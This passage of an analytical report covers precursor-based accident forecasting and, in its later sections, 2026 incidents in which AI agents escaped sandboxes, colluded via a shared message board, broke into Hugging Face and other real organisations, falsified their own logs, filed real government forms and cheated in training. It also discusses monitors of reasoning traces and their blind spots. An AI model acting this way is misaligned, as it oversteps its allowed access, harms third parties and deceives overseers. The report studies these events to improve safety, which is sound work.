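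The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had a similarly misleading record. When a blowout killed 11 workers there in April 2010, the rig had gone seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. A much more relevant warning had come four months earlier on another rig owned by the same company, Transocean. Gas rose from a well in the North Sea while the crew, believing the well had passed a pressure test, was replacing heavy drilling fluid with seawater. The Deepwater Horizon crew made the same mistake. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the crew had never received the lessons from the North Sea.

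These cases show that injury rates can mislead, but they don't show that better measurements would reliably predict explosions. Such predictions are hard to test because major explosions are rare. If each refinery had one every 1,000 years on average, researchers who followed 100 refineries for a decade would expect to see only one.

Researchers therefore often try to predict leaks instead. In 2010 the Norwegian engineer Jan Erik Vinnem and colleagues compared oil and gas leaks on offshore installations with workers' answers to a safety survey. They found a significant correlation between the answers and the number of leaks, although earlier attempts to explain the leaks had been inconclusive. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because workers may have given worse answers after seeing leaks, and a leak is only a precursor that also needs an ignition source to cause an explosion.

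### Do airlines with more incidents have more deaths?

In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Barnett and Wang tested how well minor events predict major accidents at the largest American airlines. They compared each airline's rate of incidents and non-fatal accidents with the risk that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. To calculate that risk, they added up the proportion of passengers killed in each crash, regardless of how many were on board, and divided the total by the number of flights. A crash that killed a fifth of the passengers counted as 0.2.

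Between January 1990 and March 1996, airlines with more incidents had slightly lower death rates. The correlation was −0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rates rise together perfectly. It was −0.29 for non-fatal accidents and −0.34 for serious non-fatal accidents. Heinrich's triangle would suggest the opposite, with more severe events being the better guide to deaths. Barnett and Wang conclude that airlines should learn from non-fatal events but that passengers cannot use them to judge which airline is safest.

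One possible reason is that careful airlines report more. But the correlations may also be due to chance, because fatal crashes were so rare that luck could account for most of the differences in death rates. Barnett and Wang make this point about a slightly longer period, 1987 to 1996, when the big established airlines had only 15 accidents that killed passengers. USAir had the worst record, with a risk about five times that of the others, but there was an 11% chance that luck alone would give some airline such a large share of the losses. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'.

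If the differences in death rates are mostly luck, even a perfect measure of safety would correlate poorly with them. The study also included few airlines. With ten airlines, for example, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant. The study is good evidence against ranking airlines by their incidents over a few years, but it does not show that incidents and crashes are unrelated.

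### When a count of precursors is a useful guide

Halving the number of precursors halves the accidents that follow from them only if the probability that a precursor leads to an accident stays the same, and that probability can change a great deal. Barnett and Wang note that between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents on major American airlines doubled, while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds. The risk of death per reported event therefore fell about sixfold. Flying may have become safer, airlines may have reported more minor events, or both.

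A count of precursors is therefore most useful when those events could lead to the accident in question, and when later safeguards and people's reporting habits have changed little. The releases from the stack at Texas City could lead to a major accident, but most of the refinery's personal injuries could not. Even a good count is usually a guide to where the danger is greater rather than to when an accident will happen.

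The rate of a minor event should be calculated using only the activity in which the event could occur. Suppose an AI developer's agents attempt 50 forbidden deletions in 100,000 tasks, but only 10,000 of those tasks give them access to files they could delete. The rate is 0.5 per 1,000 tasks overall, or 5 per 1,000 tasks with access. If the developer then adds 100,000 tasks without access, the overall rate halves, even though the agents are just as likely to attempt a deletion when they have access.

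An AI developer could repeat BP's mistake by counting its chatbot's false or offensive answers, seeing the number fall each year, and concluding that its agents are under control. Those answers do harm, but their number is of little use in predicting whether an agent would destroy records or turn off its own monitoring. Blocked attempts to do those things are much closer to the accident. However, a new model might make fewer attempts but succeed more often, so the risk could rise even as the number of blocked attempts falls.

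## Can the odds of an accident never yet seen be estimated from milder events?

Counting precursors can show where the danger is greater, but some decisions depend on the probability of an accident that has never happened. For example, before releasing an AI agent that has never destroyed a customer's records in testing, a developer may want to know how often it will do so after release. Nuclear analysts would use an event tree, but AI developers can draw one only for narrow kinds of accident. Without one, the developer can count the tasks that ended safely, or measure how close the worst of them came to an accident and extrapolate.

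### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent completes n independent tasks without an accident. If the chance of an accident on each task is p, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make the record less than 5% likely. The highest value that remains, called the 95% upper bound, is approximately:

p = 3/n

A record of 10,000 clean tasks therefore shows only that the agent has accidents on fewer than about 3 tasks in 10,000. If customers gave it a million tasks a day, it could still have about 300 accidents a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million clean tasks. If one accident happens along the way, the developer needs about 4.7 million tasks in total, with no second accident.

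A clean record is also a weak guide to the future. Suppose an analyst starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the analyst should give the system only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that controls an aircraft or a reactor. If the software may fail on only one in a billion 10-hour flights, a single copy that just meets this limit would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to about 114 years, and one failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

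Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they already fixed. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough once they had removed 23 bugs. But if they tested ten inputs a second, they would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug alone.

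Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the reliability people require of the most critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate.

AI developers can test on a much larger scale. A company running a million copies of an agent would complete Butler and Finelli's 10 billion hours in about 14 months. However, a million copies doing nearly identical tasks do not provide a million independent trials, and the company would probably replace the model before the test ended.

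### Extrapolating from the worst events so far

An accident-free record doesn't distinguish tasks the agent handled perfectly from tasks in which only one permission check prevented disaster. Extreme value theory uses that difference. Engineers use this branch of statistics to estimate, for example, the chance of a higher sea level than any on record. Its central result is that, under fairly general conditions, the most extreme values in many kinds of data follow one of a few formulas, even if the ordinary values follow very different patterns.

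Analysts choose a high threshold and look only at events beyond it. If the threshold is high enough, the generalised Pareto distribution gives the chance that one of these events goes further still:

P(X > u + y, given that X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

- X is the severity of an event, such as the height of a flood.
- u is the threshold.
- y is the distance beyond the threshold.
- σ (sigma) is the scale, which sets how far beyond the threshold events typically go.
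- ξ (xi) is the shape, which sets how quickly more extreme events become rarer.

When the shape is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so each equal increase in severity reduces the chance by the same factor. Extreme events are more common than in this case when the shape is positive, and severity has a maximum when the shape is negative. To estimate how often accidents happen, analysts multiply the formula's result by the rate of events beyond the threshold.

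The answer depends heavily on the shape. Suppose the scale is 1 and an accident lies at a distance of 10 beyond the threshold.

| Shape | Chance that an event beyond the threshold becomes an accident |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 4 in 1,000 |
| 0 | About 4.5 in 100,000 |
| −0.05 | About 1 in a million |
| −0.1 | Zero |

Changing the shape from −0.05 to 0.2 makes an accident more than 4,000 times as likely, yet the two shapes are hard to tell apart. If the true shape is near 0, an estimate from 100 events beyond the threshold has a standard error of about 0.1. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2, which would make the accident impossible, to 0.2, which would give it a probability of 4 in 1,000. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side would take about 1,500 such events. Lowering the threshold provides more events, but they may be too ordinary for the formula to apply.

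*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) identifies three ways researchers testing language models can get a false result about the shape of the tail. They may have too few samples, use a score with a fixed maximum, or try different thresholds until they find something interesting. The paper recommends deciding on the checks before seeing the data.

### A test on real roads

Road crashes are a good test of this method because they are rare at any one place but common enough overall to check the predictions. According to *NsBM-GAT* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, Songchitruksa and Tarko developed the first concrete extreme value model linking dangerous traffic events to crashes.

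Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, studied eight hours of traffic at each of 12 American intersections with traffic lights. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving the spot where two paths crossed and another arriving there. A gap of zero means a collision. They took the one to three shortest gaps from each 15-minute period, fitted a close relative of the formula above, and extrapolated to zero. They fitted the model without crash records, so they could compare its predictions with four years of daytime right-angle crashes. The results come from their longer account of the study, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*.

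| Actual crashes in four years | Predicted crashes | 95% interval for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 35.6 | 0 to 850 |
| 7 | 387 | 4 to 1,981 |
| 7 | 9.6 | 0 to 657 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| 6 | 6.5 | 0 to 169 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 to 253 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0 to 44 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 to 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 291 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 112 |

Some of the predictions are impressively close for a day's filming. Songchitruksa and Tarko report that seven of the 12 were statistically consistent with the actual number of crashes, though two of these seem to be intersections that had one crash when the model predicted practically none. Without the intersection predicted to have 387 crashes, the correlation between predicted and actual crashes is 0.93, but it falls to about 0.64 if the intersection with 18 crashes is also left out.

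The three intervals of "0 to 0" are more worrying than the very wide ones because they look precise. The intersections with these intervals had 11 crashes between them. At the one with three crashes, the fitted shape parameter was −0.83. With this negative shape, the model implied that even the shortest gap in four years would be about 2.4 seconds, which made a crash look impossible.

Songchitruksa and Tarko found likely explanations for the two worst errors. Where the model predicted 387 crashes, traffic often backed up into the intersection, and cars crept past one another with very short gaps. The model treated these gaps as if they were as dangerous as those left by a driver running a red light. The model predicted no crashes at an intersection that had had seven, but it rained there for two hours of the day's filming, and drivers probably took more care. A simulation suggested that three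 to six weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as four years of crash records, though more filming would not by itself stop the model from overrating the danger of short gaps between slow cars.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tried the idea with simulated near misses. Engineers could use these to assess an intersection before building it. They simulated traffic at five intersections in Leeds, England, with an AI model trained on over 1,000 hours of real driving. For each near miss, they calculated how soon the vehicles would have collided if neither had changed speed or direction. They then applied the generalised Pareto formula to these times.

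When they analysed five one-hour simulations of each intersection separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% intervals for the actual crash rates. For example, they predicted 4.25 crashes a year at an intersection that had averaged 2.67, and 0.49 at one that had averaged 0.33. When they pooled the simulations before fitting the formula, only three predictions fell within the intervals. At one intersection, which had averaged one crash a year, the prediction dropped from 1.79 to 0.01.

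This test was also easy to pass because the intersections had so few crashes that the intervals were wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every intersection would have fallen within all five intervals.

The simulated vehicles sometimes crashed, but counting those crashes gave much worse predictions. For the intersection with 2.67 crashes a year, the count implied 47,304 a year. Liu and colleagues think this happened because the AI model had learned from many near misses but hardly any crashes. A simulation can therefore be realistic enough for studying near misses but not for counting accidents.

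### Forecasting rare AI behaviour

Developers usually evaluate a language model with hundreds or thousands of queries, but the public may send it billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used extreme value theory to bridge part of this gap.

A model's answers vary, so it may refuse a dangerous request hundreds of times and then comply. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Like the gap between two cars that nearly collide, this probability shows how close a harmless event came to being harmful.

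The researchers had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then measured how likely several of Anthropic's Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer to each query. They could calculate this from the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, without waiting for it to produce the answer.

To make a forecast, they took a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries and kept the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities. They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plotted the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high. They fitted a straight line to the ten points and extended it to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

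For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10^−6 chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10^−3 chance. The exponent has halved, so the method predicts it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 would have a 10^−1.5 chance, or about 3%, and the riskiest of 100,000 would have about an 18% chance.

By fitting a straight line, Jones and colleagues in effect assume that the scores have a shape parameter of 0. This lets them avoid estimating the shape from ten points, but if the assumption is wrong, the error grows the further they extrapolate.

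The forecasts were useful but rough. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all sample sizes, 72% were, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands. Most of these probabilities were tiny, and in absolute terms the average error was less than two percentage points. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method.

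In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

They also tested whether standing instructions, such as telling a model to act as a health assistant, could lead it to choose a dangerous action. The model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no instructions in the sample had made the dangerous choice more likely than not, the forecast of that choice's highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do on a real task.

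Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most about 1,000 times their sample size, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much. They expect the method to work at that scale but have not shown that it does.

Later researchers have tried to measure rare behaviour with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal calculations, then corrected for the change. Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. Each appearance of the answer then counts as 1/2,000 of an appearance. In 500 attempts, the unsafe version would produce the answer about 100 times, enough for a decent estimate, whereas the original would probably never produce it. This method, called importance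 sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly.

Angell and colleagues also showed that judging a model by one answer per request can be misleading. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. It complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 74% at least once when each request was tried 10,000 times.

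*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how often a model gives extreme answers, without access to the model's internals. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme answers, searches nearby for prompts whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeats. If each of three rounds kept the top tenth, for example, the final group would represent one prompt in 1,000. The researchers used the method to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave extremely long answers. But they assembled the prompts mathematically, and they warn that the results do not show how often real users would see such answers.

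OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses real conversations instead. The company removes identifying details from recent conversations and has a new model write the next reply. It then counts the misbehaviour and compares this with the rate after release. This makes the test more realistic, but the 3/n bound still applies. If a behaviour never appears in a million replayed conversations, it could still happen three times in every million.

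### What makes these forecasts fail

Extrapolation assumes that severe events come from the same process as milder ones. That assumption was false for the creeping cars in Indiana and is false for some injury triangles. An AI agent might often try to delete files because it misunderstands vague instructions. Developers could not use the severity of those mistakes to estimate how often an agent might deliberately disable its monitoring to pursue an aim of its own. They could analyse the two kinds of event separately, but only if they can tell them apart and have seen enough of each.

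The method also needs a measure of severity that reaches a known value when the accident happens. For cars, that value is a gap of zero. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close an AI system is to escaping human control. Jones and colleagues could forecast how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking answer, but they could not calculate how likely that choice was to end in catastrophe.

The estimate also depends on the system and its surroundings staying the same. Two hours of rain may have spoiled one of the traffic forecasts. AI developers often replace their models, and customers find new uses for them. A developer can repeat the measurements for each version, as OpenAI does with its replayed conversations, but old conversations won't include uses that customers find later.

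Finally, these methods assume that nobody is looking for the weak point. That is true of storms hitting a sea wall, but someone attacking an AI model can try thousands of wordings and keep whichever works best. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to a model's answers, so their forecasts may be too low for models that such attackers can use.

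The AI system might also break this assumption. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, both its clean record and its near misses will make it look safer than it is.

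## What did AI developers learn from the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had asked them to. OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehave in similar ways in May and June, but nobody stopped the tests for long.

OpenAI had isolated its agents to prevent this kind of harm, so in that sense the break-in was an accident. It was also a precursor to something worse, because agents that can do this might one day permanently escape their developer's control. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot".

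### Two months of warnings

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that reconstructed the events. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers where an agent can run programs without affecting anything outside. Most were supposed to work alone, and many had no internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal service.

On 8 May, during training, an agent received a task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the shared service and failed. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note on the service asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, some agents had used the service to get online. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without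 permission.

On 26 June, agents taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious network activity. The staff traced it to the agents and found that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

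Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it went down. Staff investigated the next day and discovered the takeover. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and told the software's maker. They restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had built a new message board and were back on the internet.

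Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and realized the next day that its agents were responsible. By then the agents had also broken into part of OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026).

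In the technical report, OpenAI concludes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter OpenAI post from the same day, says that they "should have". The second wording is franker because it admits a failure rather than just a missed opportunity.

OpenAI's staff had detected the problem in May and partly explained it by 27 June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Bert Dunn's memo about emergency cooling similarly stalled inside Babcock & Wilcox before the Three Mile Island accident.

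After the outage, staff also fixed the specific weaknesses the agents had used, but not the wider class of problem. The agents still had tasks they could not complete and a shared service where they could look for help, and they found another way out in about a day.

The decision on 27 June may have looked more reasonable then than it does now. ExploitGym asks agents to find and exploit weaknesses, so staff might expect it to set off alarms. A fair judgement also depends on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Still, staff had established that the agents were communicating when they were supposed to be isolated, so this was not an ordinary false alarm.

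### Which rules could OpenAI have written in June?

In August, OpenAI announced many changes, some of which it was still putting in place. The table compares the main changes with what its staff had seen, or could have found in their records, by the end of June.

| New rule | Could OpenAI have written it by the end of June? |
|---|---|
| If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they must pause the activity | Yes. On 27 June staff found real unauthorised activity and let the test continue |
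| Define which teams must respond to misbehaviour and who can stop or restart a run | Yes. One team had seen the message board in late May, but the news did not reach the right leaders |
| Escalate attempts to get around a boundary or to communicate between isolated agents | Yes. Staff had seen both by late May |
| Keep high-risk agents off the internet, including by indirect routes | Yes. Agents had used an indirect route by 26 May |
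| Monitor the reasoning traces of the most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests | Yes. Agents wrote openly about their plans, and OpenAI already used such monitors elsewhere |
| Reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | Yes. The agents in May were looking for files they could not get |
| Run risky code in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation | Partly. Agents had taken over a shared service in June, but took over a machine hosting a sandbox only on 9 July |
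| Train models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents | Partly. Agents were trading requests in May, but the clearest case of one agent overcoming another's doubts came in July |

OpenAI could therefore have written six of these eight rules before its agents reached Hugging Face's servers in July. Adopting all six at once may not have been the right choice, because monitoring every training run is expensive and OpenAI says its response caused significant costs and delays. But pausing one test for a few days would have caused little expense or delay, and it was probably the most valuable thing anyone could have done on 27 June.

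OpenAI says that its current monitoring of reasoning traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. Staff also received an alert in June, two weeks before the breach. The 30-minute rule more directly addresses the failure to prevent the breach despite that alert, if staff would have classed the alert as severe.

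The company also paused the later stage of training for the models it planned to release next. In late August, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.

### When training rewards the wrong behaviour

OpenAI's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded the behaviour that led to the break-in. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did, including any cheating that the grader did not detect.

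In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, although the website had no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer it was using, changed the time and also received the reward.

OpenAI then searched the records of one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. Agents had probed their surroundings more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, had risen sharply. Anyone who tracked only the overall rate would have missed this rise and made a mistake like BP's at Texas City.

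Impossible tasks made matters worse. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the break-in. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI could have counted the unsolved tasks before July, and the count would have been a useful leading indicator.

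Anthropic tested the link between cheating and dangerous behaviour more directly. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 sets of tasks that Anthropic staff knew models could cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than the same model before this training, and more than several models that Anthropic had released. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause such behaviour. But Anthropic chose only flawed tasks, so the experiment does not show how much harm a few such tasks would do in an ordinary training run.

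Anthropic had acted on some precursors before July. In February it discarded three days of a model's training after noticing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. However, its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the company says its monitoring work had largely not covered evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran.

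### The search for similar cases

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, and it found three more incidents within days, according to CBS News. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July. Unlike United's warning about the approach to Dulles, OpenAI's warning reached a competitor in two days, because OpenAI had made it public.

Anthropic published its first results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to break into fictional targets and were told that they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had left the models connected to the internet.

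In four of the runs, a model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

Only about one run in 23,500 had led to a break-in, so staff who read a few hundred records by hand would probably have found none. Even Anthropic's automated search missed a batch of records. In September the company reported a fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months even though Anthropic had the evidence. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

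Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. It relied heavily on the models' reasoning traces, in which the models often described the real internet as a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said.

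Anthropic's researchers reran the model that published the harmful package, starting from various points in the original run and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not make it behave much better. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

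The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking test 43 times on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In nine runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, but no longer does so by default. Sabin reports that Meta also said at least one of its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

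On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that they ranged from hiding mistakes to searching public websites for other people's access keys. In one case, a model made up earnings data it could not find. In two others, models uploaded material to public websites without asking the user. These incidents were less serious than the Hugging Face break-in, but in several of them a model could not get what it needed and looked for it somewhere it should not have.

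The same pattern appeared in ordinary office tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted forms on real websites and worked around limits on data access. Anthropic says the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department form. None were processed. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that the agents did this after practice versions of the website failed to load.

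A useful rule could therefore cover far more than hacking tests. Developers could check that every task is possible before giving it to an agent, and teach agents to stop and report when a task turns out to be impossible.

### New procedures, and what happened next

Anthropic paused its hacking tests in July and restarted them with new safeguards. If an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, an automated monitor now blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest hacking tests to stronger sandboxes.

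It asked outside testers who use its unreleased models without the usual hacking safeguards to follow similar rules. Before a test, they should check that the sandbox is sealed, let the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. They should also give the model explicit limits. For example, "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because the second may be false and gives the model no instruction for that case.

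OpenAI created a process for any employee to flag a suspected incident, and it set itself deadlines for publishing the results. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled.

Some evidence suggests that problems continued after the first fixes. OpenAI's own agents were back online a day after it resumed testing in July. At Anthropic, 19 of the 20 visa applications dated from August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), so agents filed them after the company had announced its first lessons. Those lessons were mainly about hacking tests, and a visa form probably did not look like the same kind of risk. The applications show that Anthropic had not applied its July lessons widely enough, but they do not show that the rules it published on 31 August failed.

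After the visa applications came to light, Anthropic restricted internet access again. Stan reports that it turned off live access for internal tests, but IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) says only that it restricted some types of access.

Newer models also still misbehave. Anthropic simulated the task during which Claude Mythos 5 had published the harmful package. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The improvement is large but incomplete, and it is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

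### A security failure or a problem with the models?

Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. This claim is most convincing for the incidents Anthropic reported in July, because the models did not have to get past any barrier to get online. Anthropic says those incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

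The argument for basic controls is less convincing for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI should not have given supposedly isolated agents a shared service, but the agents escaped by finding weaknesses that nobody had known about, and did so again after staff had closed the first ones. Basic controls would have made this harder but might not have been enough.

The agents' behaviour once they had the opportunity is evidence of a problem with the models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. In OpenAI's account, one agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems, then changed its mind when another agent wrote "GO". Other agents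 refused to take part.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the secret codes the test asked for, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes the agents' search for answers more. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

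OpenAI found that its models became more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems in this test when it used ChatGPT's instructions and software. This result supports both readings. Better safeguards around a model can greatly reduce such attacks, but a model that needs them has not learned to stay within the limits of its task. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

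The two explanations are compatible. The break-in required agents to be both willing and able to leave their sandboxes, so fixing either problem would have prevented it. However, if the models are part of the cause, developers cannot assume that their safeguards fail independently. An agent that found a weakness could tell hundreds of others on the message board, so one discovery could defeat the same safeguard in many tests at once.

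Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads reasoning traces after the event, would have missed the harmful package because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. Developers who rely only on reading a model's reasoning could therefore make the same mistake as the model.

### What outside investigators could not examine

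Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. There was too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their data was missing a small part of the relevant activity.

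Some of the records were unreliable. The agents had researched how to alter their own records to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the records they checked. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately used. Investigators of future incidents will need logs that the agents cannot change.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the incidents during training in May, the later break-in at OpenAI, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted every important removal. They acknowledge that the risk of discouraging other developers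 from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

They were therefore well placed to explain how the agents behaved but not why OpenAI's staff had failed to act on the warnings. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account for that. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission could ask who had received Dunn's memo and what they had done with it. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a similar account of who knew about the message board in May, or of how the on-call staff reached their decision on 27 June. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and the response may reveal some of this.

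Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader, covering records from outside the period of the incidents and letting Anthropic's employees share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR all the time it needs.

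## What must AI developers report today?

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that the public learned about that year's AI incidents from AI companies, the companies their agents had broken into, independent researchers and government testers, rather than from mandatory reports. California and the European Union already required developers to report serious incidents, and New York had passed a similar law. But these laws mostly apply once somebody has suffered serious harm, so they cover accidents much better than precursors.

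### The laws in California, New York and the EU

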